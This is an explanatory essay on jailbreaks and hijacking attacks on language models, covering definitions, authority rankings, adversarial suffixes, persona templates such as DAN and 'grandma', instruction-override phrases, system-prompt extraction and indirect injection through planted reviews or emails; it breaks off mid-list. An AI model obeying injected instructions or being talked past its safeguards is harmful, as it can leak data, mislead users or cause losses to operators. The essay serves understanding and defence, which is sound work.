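# Jailbreaking attacks on language models and how they differ from hijacking attacks

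## What is a jailbreak, and what does it break?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that it was trained not to produce or that its provider's policy forbids. Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT train the underlying models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, and the models usually do refuse when a user asks plainly. A jailbreak puts the same request in a form that the model answers. It may place the request in the middle of a page of role-play, write it in an unusual encoding, or add a string of seemingly meaningless characters after it. An input counts as a jailbreak whether its author is a curious user, a criminal, or a tester whom an AI company pays to look for weaknesses (a practice called red teaming).

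A jailbreak leaves the software and the model's internals unchanged, and the next conversation starts with the same refusals as before. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why safety training fails, distinguishes jailbreaks from the attacks that machine-learning researchers had long studied, in which a doctored input makes a system err, for example by misreading a photograph. A jailbroken model instead uses an ability that its training taught it to withhold.

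The word "jailbreak" is older than chatbots. It may go back to Unix, where an administrator can confine a program to a "jail", one corner of the file system. Owners of iPhones and game consoles later used it for removing a manufacturer's restrictions, and *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, explains the current sense by reference to phones and tablets. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post collecting the first attempts, recorded several working methods by that evening. It concluded that if a system has an ability, somebody will find a way to use it, though one day's evidence is thin support for such a broad claim. On 4 December, Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, was already treating it as a pastime to get the model to suggest crimes. The press also adopted the word. Vice's *People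 are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described users who got the chatbot to produce slurs with a role-play prompt called DAN.

### How a text predictor becomes a chatbot

At the bottom of every such chatbot is a program that continues text. It first cuts the text into tokens, each typically a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. For an input x, the probability of a whole answer with the tokens y₁ to yₙ is therefore a product:

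p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the input and the part of the answer already written, so the opening words of an answer strongly influence the rest.

The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, from an enormous body of text. A pretrained model is a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with three more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, describes these examples as conversations from which the model learns to play one participant, the assistant.

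Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests. According to Wei and colleagues, developers typically fine-tune the model on human preferences and feedback from other AI systems, which makes the preferred answers more probable. A refusal is therefore predicted text like any other. The model writes that it cannot help because training has made those words the likely continuation of that sort of input, not because a separate mechanism checks the request against a list. A jailbreak conveys the forbidden request in a form that the model does not tend to refuse.

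(Refusals have also become less blunt. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date to September 2025 a change in the Model Spec from refusal to "safe completion", where the model gives what help it can inside the rules. That makes a breach harder to recognise, because a partial answer may be exactly what the provider intended.)

When someone uses the finished product, the model receives much more text than that person typed. The operator, the business or developer that runs the application, starts with a system prompt, which might tell the model that it works for a travel agency and should answer in Spanish. OpenAI calls the operator's instructions "developer messages" and reserves "system message" for its own instructions. The user's message comes after the system prompt. The input may also include retrieved data. If the model calls a tool such as a web search, the application appends the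 result to the conversation and runs the model again. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, with labels for the source of each message.

The provider may place safeguard classifiers around the model. These are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block forbidden ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also distinguishes the model from the product, which includes monitoring and policy enforcement as well. A classifier can still block a prompt that would overcome the model's refusal, or block the answer the model gives. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attack and defense techniques in large language models*, count evading either the model's refusal or a classifier as a jailbreak. That is sensible from the user's side, but it means that jailbreaking the model alone does not establish that the same attack would work against the product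 built on it.

### Whose rules a refusal enforces

A deployed chatbot works under rules from its provider, its operator and the law. The refusals relevant to jailbreaks enforce the provider's rules.

OpenAI's version is the easiest to study because the company publishes it. The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. The highest level is root rules, which come only from the Spec itself and which neither operators nor users can lift. These mostly prohibit actions such as contributing to a catastrophe or causing direct physical harm to people. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, then the operator's instructions, then the user's, and last the guidelines, which are defaults that anyone may set aside, even by implication. Web pages and other tool results have no authority of their own. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT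 ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the same basic arrangement, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer within both. The newsletter writer thezvi reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

Users are allowed to override some of these rules. For example, the Spec has a guideline against swearing, but a user can override it by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Similarly, a default rule discourages abuse, but OpenAI expects the model to insult a user who asks for a roast. Neither case is a jailbreak, because a jailbreak tries to make the model break a rule that the user has no authority to override.

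The Spec also tells the model not to let lower-ranking text, such as a command to disregard all earlier instructions, change its reading of higher-ranking principles. But this describes intended behaviour, and the model has to learn the ranking from training, just as it learns to refuse. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admitted, when it revised the Spec in October 2026, that current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

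Operators add rules that have little to do with safety. If the travel agency's system prompt restricts the chatbot to travel and a user gets it to write a sonnet, the sonnet breaks the operator's rule but no content policy. Cases like this belong with hijacking attacks, in which the attacker's task replaces the assigned one, usually through prompt injection. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) similarly separates jailbreaks from prompt injection by the attacker's goal.

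The law affects what counts as a jailbreak mostly through the provider's rules. OpenAI's root rules cover help with breaking the law, and thezvi notes that the October revision puts more weight on that purpose. Providers also forbid much that is legal. Vice reported that in ChatGPT's early months, OpenAI's content policy ruled out output related to hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception, much of which an adult may lawfully write in many countries. The rules can also vary between users of one product. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse some kinds of role-play. What counts as "policy-violating content" therefore depends on the provider, the date and sometimes the user's age group, so text that only a jailbreak would produce on one service can be an ordinary answer on another.

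### When the model simply answers

Later work relies on a definition from Wei and colleagues. Given a prompt P that asks for something the model was trained to avoid, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a modified prompt P′. *Chain-of-Lure* (2025) expresses the same idea with a function φ that returns 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The direct request normally gives φ = 1 because the model blocks it, and the attacker wants a rewritten version that gives φ = 0.

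Both definitions require the plain request to fail. If a model answers when someone asks for a forbidden thing in plain words, no jailbreak has occurred. The fault is either a gap in the policy, which never covered the request, or a gap in the training, which didn't teach the model to refuse it. OpenAI expects training gaps to persist because no training process can cover every situation in real use, and because a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

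This distinction isn't entirely clean, because many jailbreaks also exploit a gap in training, namely some odd way of asking that it missed. But with a jailbreak, the model demonstrably refuses the ordinary version of the request. Experimenters can check this. For the larger of their two test sets, Wei and colleagues kept only the 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 (the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models they tested) would answer. Without this check, answers that the model would have given anyway are counted as successes for the attack.

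A request that relies on a false claim about who is asking is harder to classify. When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in May 2024, it used the example of shoplifting. The model should not give methods to someone who wants to steal, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper to get the same list. Under Wei and colleagues' wording, this might count as a jailbreak, since the thief has modified a request and received something close to what the original request sought. OpenAI treats it as misuse by a person, which it handles through its usage policies and possibly through action against the account. OpenAI's reading seems better here, because the model gave the answer that its policy calls for. The provider still faces the awkward question of how much detail to give the shopkeeper.

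### Templates and adversarial strings

Most jailbreaks take one of two forms. We can illustrate both without dangerous content by supposing that a provider forbids its model to give out cake recipes.

A template is reusable wording with a slot into which any forbidden request can go:

> [fixed opening text] **How do I bake a sponge cake?** [fixed closing text]

The fixed text, or template, might set up a fictional scene or lay down rules for the form of the answer. Liao and colleagues distinguish the template from the malicious question that the attacker puts into it. The question is the payload, the part that states what the attacker wants, and it can be changed without changing the template. Templates therefore spread easily, because one person can write a template and thousands of others can paste their own requests into it.

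An adversarial string is a sequence of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, which a search procedure has found because it makes the model comply. When it follows the request, researchers call it a suffix:

> **How do I bake a sponge cake?** [string found by search]

A program finds such a string by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that raise the probability of a compliant answer, regardless of their meaning. The best-known method uses gradients in this search. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative, AdvPrompter, in which a second, fine-tuned language model writes the suffixes. An attack can also combine the two forms by attaching a string to a template.

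### Access, transfer and scoring

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the probability of a given output. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, though how much of the input they control varies. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker only a chat interface, with no way to edit the system prompt or earlier messages. A paying customer of OpenAI's programming interface can do more. According to the Model Spec, developers may submit conversations with "assistant" messages that the model never wrote.

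An attacker who controls how the model runs can use methods that need no clever wording. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* includes among its jailbreak strategies a 2023 method that slightly changes the model's text-generation settings, though this method falls outside a definition of jailbreaking based on inputs.

An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. Transfer matters most for strings found by search, because an attacker can run the search on a model whose weights are public and then try the resulting string on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

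Somebody or something then has to decide whether the attack worked. This is the judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. Wei and colleagues sorted responses into three groups: the model refused, the model gave an on-topic answer to the original request, or the outcome was unclear, as when a model asked about bombs explains how to make a bath bomb. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so their successes include answers that might have been useless in practice. A judge can also guide the making of an attack. Liao and colleagues give a formula for one example, the Analysis-Based Jailbreak, which they class as manual because people work out and refine the template:

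S* = arg max_S M_eval(LLM_target(S(X)))

where X is the forbidden request, S a way of rewriting it, and M_eval a judge that scores the target model's response for harm. The attackers want the rewriting with the highest score, S*. If the judge mistakes bluster for harmful content, they will end up with a prompt that produces bluster.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of requests, for which the judge decides that the attack worked. The choice between attempts and requests can change the figure greatly. If a tester tries 100 forbidden requests ten times each, and every request gets through exactly once, the success rate is 10 per cent by attempts and 100 per cent by requests.

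## How does a jailbreak differ from a hijacking attack?

A jailbreak gets a model to violate its provider's safety policy, while a hijacking attack diverts the model from the task that the operator or user assigned. Suppose an online shop's system prompt limits its support bot to discussing orders. A customer who persuades the bot to write a poem about the sea has hijacked it but has not jailbroken it, because the poem doesn't violate the safety policy.

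Jailbreaks and hijacking attacks are easy to confuse because attackers use much of the same wording for both, and a single message can be both. Experiments in which researchers tried only to hijack are a useful starting point.

### Making GPT-3 drop its job

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, ran an early set of such experiments on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI sold to developers before ChatGPT. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, each of which turned the model into a small application, such as a grammar corrector. Each application was little more than a written instruction with a slot for the user's text, and the attacker controlled only the slot. Perez and Ribeiro studied two attacks. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of performing its task. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to make it print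 the application's instructions, which the developer may regard as a trade secret.

The attacks were short, handwritten commands telling the model to ignore the text before them and print the phrase. A program called PromptInject assembled variants by changing the wording of the command, the phrase, and the delimiter, a run of characters that set the command apart from the text before it. On text-davinci-002, the most capable of the five versions of GPT-3 in the test, goal hijacking reached a success rate of 58.6 per cent with a ten-character delimiter, compared with 56.4 per cent with twenty characters and 43.6 per cent without a delimiter. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) highlights this sensitivity to the delimiter. Prompt leaking was harder. A plain command to print the instructions worked 2.9 per cent of the time, or for one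 application in 35. The best wording, which asked for a spell-check of the instructions, worked 23.6 per cent of the time.

The most useful result for the comparison with jailbreaks is that the attack's success rate varied with the target phrase. It was 58.6 per cent for a phrase declaring hatred of humans, 49.3 per cent for one calling for the killing of all humans, and 70.0 per cent for a harmless phrase. So the attack did best when it only had to override the assigned task. One explanation is that training had made the hateful phrases less likely, so the attack had to overcome that as well. Three phrases are too few to establish this, since they may have differed in other ways, but it is what we'd expect if the task and the safety policy are separate targets.

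Perez and Ribeiro also found that more capable models were generally easier to hijack, with success rates ranging from 13.8 per cent for the smallest model to 58.6 per cent for text-davinci-002. This may be because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's. But the trend was uneven. The attack worked less often on the mid-sized text-curie-001 (23.8 per cent) than on the smaller text-babbage-001 (29.5 per cent), and most of the overall rise came between text-davinci-001 (30.5 per cent) and its successor, text-davinci-002. These results are weak evidence about models in general because they cover only five related models from 2022.

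*Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) tested attacks meant to make two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Llama 2, produce either an offensive phrase or a harmless boast that somebody had beaten the system. The researchers first checked whether a plain command was enough to produce the phrase, much as Wei and colleagues checked that their models refused the plain request. A successful attack with either phrase stops the application from doing its task, but only the offensive phrase could also break a content policy.

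### Trusted and untrusted text in one prompt

Willison named prompt injection, the usual means of hijacking, two months before Perez and Ribeiro's paper. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, can make the database run it. In one of Willison's first examples, a model was told to translate a user's text, but the text made it output "LOL" and then start copying out its own instructions.

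People soon used the new term "prompt injection" for jailbreaks as well, and Willison (2024) objected. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if it relies on joining trusted text to untrusted text. *Prompt injection* (2025), a collection of his blog posts, explains that prompt injection targets applications that join a developer's prompt to somebody else's input, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model.

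Joining instructions with outside text is dangerous because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) traces prompt injection to this feature of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Database engineers can send the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database never runs that text as a command. Language models have no such enforced separation, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), and the models resolve conflicting instructions by rules of thumb learned in training.

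The sea poem meets Willison's criterion because the shop's instructions and the customer's message go into the same prompt. A hobbyist's role-play that gets forbidden text from a model run at home with no system prompt does not meet it, because the hobbyist's message isn't combined with anyone else's instructions.

But a system can meet this criterion without being attacked. The support bot joins trusted and untrusted text every time a customer asks about a parcel. Joining them can even cause trouble without an attacker. Willison describes a case in which a model received a question about the meaning of life along with search results from his own software documentation, and the results included a sample instruction to pretend to be a witty gerbil. He called this an accidental injection.

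### Objectives inside and outside the permitted set

We can tell an attack from an ordinary message only if we know what the model ought to be doing. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definitions. The paper is about agents, which are models that act by calling tools, but its definitions also fit chatbots.

Let O be the set of objectives that the safety rules permit. A function H_p takes the user's prompt p and returns the objective behind it, o₀. Another function, H_Tr, takes the trajectory Tr, the record of what the agent has done and observed so far, and returns 1 if it serves a given objective and 0 if it doesn't. Write o_system for the objective in the developer's instructions. Then:

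- **Jailbreak:** o₀ ∉ O
- **Direct prompt injection:** H_Tr(Tr, o_system) = 0, because the user has asked the agent to put the user's commands above the developer's

Siu and colleagues add that the safety rules would allow the task in a direct injection. A jailbreak therefore seeks an objective the safety rules forbid, while a direct injection seeks one that they allow but that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. Their example is a customer service agent told never to reveal the company's pricing algorithms. A customer who gets the agent to explain them has carried out a direct injection, but an internal auditor might properly ask for the same explanation. By contrast, the safety rules forbid giving anyone instructions for a biological weapon.

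That contrast is slightly too simple, because providers' rules also depend partly on the user, as OpenAI's principles for teenagers show. But it does explain why the same words, such as a request for a poem about the sea, can be a hijack in one application and a normal request to a general-purpose chatbot.

An attack counts as indirect injection only if the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, such as a web page, and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F. The recipe is an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's objective, so this is not indirect injection. If a summarising agent follows an email's instruction to send customer data to an outside address, both conditions are met.

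I have two reservations about the definitions.

If a hijacking must involve a permissible task, no single request can be both a jailbreak and a hijacking. A customer who gets the support bot to produce slurs would then have carried out only a jailbreak, even though the bot plainly broke the shop's rule too. The definition without that condition is better because it counts the request as both.

Siu and colleagues present their functions as ideals that real defences only approximate. For jailbreaks, nearly all the difficulty lies in approximating H_p, which identifies a prompt's real objective. If someone hides a forbidden request in a bedtime story, the apparent objective is a story, but the real one is the forbidden content. A system that could always recover the real objective would be very hard to jailbreak. Their formula also counts a plain request for something forbidden as a jailbreaking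 attempt, whereas Wei and colleagues required a modified prompt.

### The rank of the rule that gives way

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a review of prompt-injection research organised around a taxonomy called PIAtlas, separates injections from other attacks by the authority of each piece of text. Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, such as web pages and tool results. In an injection, the attacker puts text into u or d that the model treats as authoritative, causing it to violate s or the original intent of u. Under their definition, an attack with no s or u to override is not an injection, however the attacker phrases it.

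They then summarise several vendors' documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, as a ranking:

| Authority | Where the text or rule comes from |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The provider's system prompt |
| High | The operator's prompt and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's message and settings |
| Low or none | The model's earlier answers and working notes |
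| None | Web pages, retrieved documents, tool results, uploaded files, and text quoted inside a user's message |

Text from a lower rank should not override an instruction from a higher one. Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection as a breach of this principle anywhere below the top rank, and jailbreaks as attacks on the top rank. Under this definition, a user who pastes a stranger's document into a chat and asks for a summary can fall victim to an injection even if the model has no tools or system prompt, because the document may override the user's request.

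The ranking is not a standard, and the division between the top rank and those below it does not always match the limits of the provider's policy. Willison gives the example of ChatGPT's image generator, which received many of its restrictions through a system prompt. A user who overrides one of these restrictions has broken a second-rank rule, so the attack is an injection when classified by rank. But if the resulting picture is one that OpenAI forbids, the attack is a jailbreak when classified by target, and the user achieved it by injection.

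### Four attacks compared

The shop's support bot and a bare model, one running with no system prompt, give us a case of each combination.

| Attack | Whose rule breaks | Who wrote the text | Who is harmed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets a sea poem from the support bot | The shop's | The customer | The shop, slightly, since it pays for the poem | Hijacking only |
| A user talks a bare model into slurs by giving it a persona | The provider's | The user | The people the slurs insult, if the user spreads them, and the provider's reputation | Jailbreak only |
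| A planted product review makes the bot abuse customers | The shop's and the provider's | An outsider | The customers, and then the shop | Both |
| A customer extracts the system prompt | The shop's rule of secrecy | The customer | The shop, if the prompt held anything sensitive | Neither |

In the persona case, the user asks the model to play a character who isn't bound by the usual rules. The bare model has no assigned task, so there is nothing to hijack. Damianakis and Psounis make the same point with the "grandma" exploit, in which a user asks the model to give dangerous instructions in the voice of a fondly remembered grandmother.

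Suppose a customer asks about an order and the bot looks up the product page, where somebody has planted a review containing an instruction to insult whoever is asking. The bot stops helping with the order, which makes this a hijack, and produces abuse that the provider's policy forbids, which makes it a jailbreak as well. Siu and colleagues would classify it only as an indirect injection, because they define jailbreaks by the objective of an authenticated user, and the customer's question was innocent. Their definition excludes forbidden output caused by an outsider, which a definition based on the output would include.

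The last row is the most debatable. Siu and colleagues count extraction of the system prompt as direct injection, and *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* describes prompt leaking as redirecting the original goal towards reproducing the prompt. The bot does briefly stop discussing orders, but the attacker changes its task only to obtain a secret. Treating the case separately also makes practical sense, because the shop can defend against it by leaving sensitive information out of the system prompt, which does nothing against the other attacks.

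Hijacking is mostly trivial, as in the sea poem example, when the application has no private data or tools, but the harm grows with what the application can do. Willison's standard example is a personal assistant that can read and send email. An outsider emails it an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them. The instruction contains nothing hateful, sexual or dangerous, and the user could properly have given it. Van hamme's *Unmasking Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a screening system will approve them. The system's output might be a single sentence recommending the applicant.

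Such attacks are no longer hypothetical. Damianakis and Psounis cite a working exploit that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections.

Willison concluded in March 2024 that prompt injection was far more serious than jailbreaking. He thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, and he knew of no real crime that had depended on one. His argument about hijacking still holds because it rests on what applications can do, but his low estimate of the harm from jailbreaks assumed that criminals had other sources for whatever a model could tell them, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve.

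The difference also matters to buyers of security software. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block the grandmother story but let through the request to forward the sales figures. The forwarding request is suspicious only because of where it came from, so the detector would need information about its source. A high refusal rate on a list of toxic requests is also weak evidence that a model resists hijacking. Damianakis and Psounis leave such lists out of their collection of injection data because they contain no instructions to override.

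### Does one class contain the other?

Sander Schulhoff, who runs the teaching site Learn Prompting, used to regard jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He took injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking a chatbot into breaking the company's terms of service. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* reports that OWASP, a body that publishes lists of software risks, also files jailbreaking under prompt injection. Both attacks work through crafted input, but a model with no developer prompt can be jailbroken even though there is no trusted prompt to inject text into. One could reply that safety training is itself a kind of trusted instruction, which the user's text overrides. But training is not text in the prompt, so this reply means giving up Willison's criterion that injection requires untrusted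 text to be joined to a trusted prompt.

In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff recounts changing his mind after a public discussion that included Willison. His new account overcorrects by describing jailbreaking as something done to a model without any developer instructions, yet one of his examples is the DAN role-play in ChatGPT, which has instructions from OpenAI. His example of injection doesn't clearly separate the two attacks either. A visitor to a book-recommendation site tells the model to threaten the president, and if the model complies, it has abandoned its task and very likely broken its provider's policy as well.

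Van hamme proposes that jailbreaking is a goal and prompt injection is a method that can serve it. This is close to right, and it explains why arguments about which class contains the other don't get resolved, since a goal and a method are different kinds of thing. But Van hamme calls any tricky prompt an injection, so even a jailbreak of a bare model counts as one. If we use Willison's narrower meaning of injection, jailbreaking and hijacking are both goals, and injection is a method that can serve either. Liao and colleagues lose this distinction by treating "prompt injection" and "goal hijacking" as two names for the same thing.

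*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead distinguishes the attacks by style, with jailbreaking disguising a malicious prompt as a benign one and prompt injection disguising user input as system-level instructions. Many attacks fit this description, but the two classes also share disguises. Damianakis and Psounis found that prompt injections use personas, wording that suppresses refusals, and meaningless strings, all of which are familiar from jailbreak research. Fake system messages make up only one of their six classes of injection. An attack may also need no disguise, since the customer who wants a sea poem may simply ask for it.

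Damianakis and Psounis conclude that jailbreaks and hijacking attacks are overlapping classes, neither of which contains the other, and this account fits the cases best. Zhang and colleagues likewise separate the two by objective and add that they often compound each other, since an injection that hijacks an agent may then cause it to use its tools unsafely. The techniques also overlap. Willison observes that adversarial strings from jailbreak research can break defences against injection, especially those that use another AI model to spot attacks.

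Nobody can jailbreak a model that has no safety training, because it has no refusals to overcome, but an outsider can still hijack it with an email. Willison has met people who dismiss prompt injection because they want uncensored models. They have misunderstood the risk, because their assistant could still send their password-reset emails to a stranger.

Some writers use "hijacking" more loosely. *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization* (2024) describes goal hijacking as subverting a prompt's original intent to get responses that a chatbot would normally filter out, such as racist remarks. This definition requires a jailbreak, so it excludes the sea poem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* places prompt injection under "instruction hijacking attacks", but says the most common measure of success is the share of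 prompts that contribute to a harmful response. By that measure, the sea poem would count as a failure even though the attacker got what they wanted.

Interpretability researchers also use "hijacking" in a different sense, to describe an adversarial suffix capturing the model's attention so that the suffix's tokens have an outsized influence on the answer. This is how some jailbreaks work, and it can happen in a model that has no assigned task.

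## What other targets are there, and how do published schemes classify attacks?

Besides the safety policy and the assigned task, attackers may target secrets in the system prompt, the model's training data, the availability of the service, or the tools and accounts that the model can use. Published classifications cover these targets unevenly, and many sort attacks by something else, such as their wording or how the attacker found them. The same attack can therefore have seemingly unrelated names in two different schemes.

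### Targets beyond the policy and the task

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, collected attacks that mostly don't seek forbidden content. They made nearly all of them with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which uses gradients to search for adversarial strings, and ran most tests on Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model. The attacks differed mainly in the output that the search aimed for. They usually scored an attack by how much of the target text the model produced, averaged over 50 attempts, so their percentages aren't exactly success rates.

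Some of the strings made the model repeat its system prompt, even though the researchers had told it never to reveal it. They tested the strings on system prompts that the search hadn't used, and one string scored 90.4 per cent. Another, which also got the model to send the prompt to the attacker through an imaginary email tool, scored 54.7 per cent. Many applications in OpenAI's GPT store are distinctive because of their system prompts, so a rival who obtains the prompt can clone the application.

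Training data is harder for an operator to protect because it leaves traces in the model's weights. An attacker may be able to make a model reproduce passages of its training text word for word, or infer from its answers whether a particular record was in that text (membership inference). There seems to be less literature on these attacks than on jailbreaks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 507 types of attack and attack-finding method, with only two entries for recovering training data and seven for extracting system prompts.

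Attacks on availability make the service slow, expensive or useless. One string from Geiping and colleagues, when added to the prompt, lengthened the average answer from 128 tokens to 6,019, most of it gibberish. They note that a stricter limit on answer length would have contained this. Other strings, only 16 tokens long, made the model end the conversation at once. Reasoning models give attackers more to exploit because they write out long working before they answer. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack called OverThink that made such models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly, so a user might notice only the delay. Another attack, ThinkTrap, cut a service's throughput to 1 per cent of capacity with five requests a minute.

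The user can be a target too. Geiping and colleagues found a string of Chinese characters that made the model return a web address the attacker had chosen when somebody asked for a translation. A Chinese reader would recognise the string as gibberish, but other people might paste it into a chatbot and click the link.

In the researchers' best-known example, the victim is the operator. The researchers set up a chatbot for an imaginary car dealer, with a system prompt that forbade refunds and described the bot's answers as legally binding. A string of 64 tokens got the bot to promise a full refund every time, and a similar string worked 41 per cent of the time on the largest Llama 2 chat model. A bot with access to the dealer's payment system might have sent the money instead of only promising it.

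Iyer and colleagues use that difference to separate targets. They class an attack as a bypass of the safety policy if it succeeds when the model outputs harmful text, such as malware source code, and as system hijacking if it succeeds only when the model does something, such as running the code or calling a tool. The distinction is useful to defenders because content filters help with harmful text, while limits on the model's permissions help with harmful actions. But it doesn't clearly cover the dealer's refund or the shop bot's sea poem, which are hijacks in the previous section's sense even though the output is harmless as text and the model takes no action.

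Geiping and colleagues tested models from 2023 and had access to the weights, so their percentages are weak evidence about today's commercial systems. The experiments do show that one search method can work for many targets.

### Where NIST, OWASP and MITRE put jailbreaks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the most elaborate official scheme. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, the attacker's goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge. The goals are the properties of the system that the attacker wants to violate, so they correspond closely to what this section calls targets.

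NIST's index of attacks on generative AI has groups for availability, integrity and privacy violations, misuse, and supply chain attacks. It has no entry called "jailbreak". "Prompt injection" appears in every group except supply chain attacks, and is the only entry under misuse. Cisco, which employs two of the co-authors, describes misuse as an objective unique to generative AI, and gives the example of an attacker who uses direct prompts to get past a model's defences and obtain harmful output. In NIST's terms, a jailbreak is therefore a misuse violation by prompt injection, even when there is no trusted prompt to inject into. The other targets fit less neatly. NIST lists extraction of prompts and training data under privacy, which makes sense, but it also puts "compromising connected resources" there, and the privacy label fits stolen emails better than a fraudulent payment.

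OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications classifies attacks by their risk to an application, since its readers are mainly people who build and secure applications. The first entry in the 2025 edition is prompt injection, which includes jailbreaking. Leaked system prompts and runaway consumption of resources have separate entries. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by the attacker's tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Its 2025 versions list jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate techniques.

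OWASP classifies jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, MITRE treats it as a separate but related category, and NIST treats it as one of several things an attacker can achieve through prompt injection. A security team's count of "prompt injection" incidents will therefore depend on which scheme it follows.

### Sorting by wording

Academic schemes tend to assume that the attack is a jailbreak and classify it by how it works. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) divide jailbreaks into seven families by the mechanism that gets them past the model's safeguards. They applied the scheme to 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model. The students succeeded in 185 of these conversations.

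| Family | What the attacker does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradually worsening requests | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role or sets the request in a story | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, authority, emotion or pressure | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model with side tasks, puzzles or very long text | 13.1% |
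| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction, such as an order never to refuse, against the safety training | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is running in a special unrestricted mode | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the request with misspellings, codes or uncommon languages | 9.4% |

"Data poisoning" usually means corrupting a model's training data, as it does in NIST's index, but here it means corrupting the conversation.

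The ranking deserves little weight because most conversations belong to several families and the students had nine different tasks. In some tasks, students had to extract the system prompt, discover a hidden word, or break an arbitrary rule that the researchers had put in the system prompt, so the target wasn't the safety policy. The rule-breaking task had a success rate of 48 per cent, so a family could look effective just because students often used it there. Requests with no technique, which aren't jailbreaks by the definition in the first section, worked 6.4 per cent of the time.

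The scheme helped with detection. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 91 of the successful conversations and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9 per cent of the attempts without the list of families and 78.0 per cent with it. All 91 were attacks, so the test could not show whether the list also made GPT-5 more likely to wrongly flag innocent users. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, finding on average only 22 per cent of the correct families without the list and 26 per cent with it.

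### Sorting by search method, and by what the attacker asks for

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, also arrive at seven types, but only some of theirs resemble the seven families:

- Logprob-based attacks use gradients, token probabilities or similar signals to improve the input step by step.
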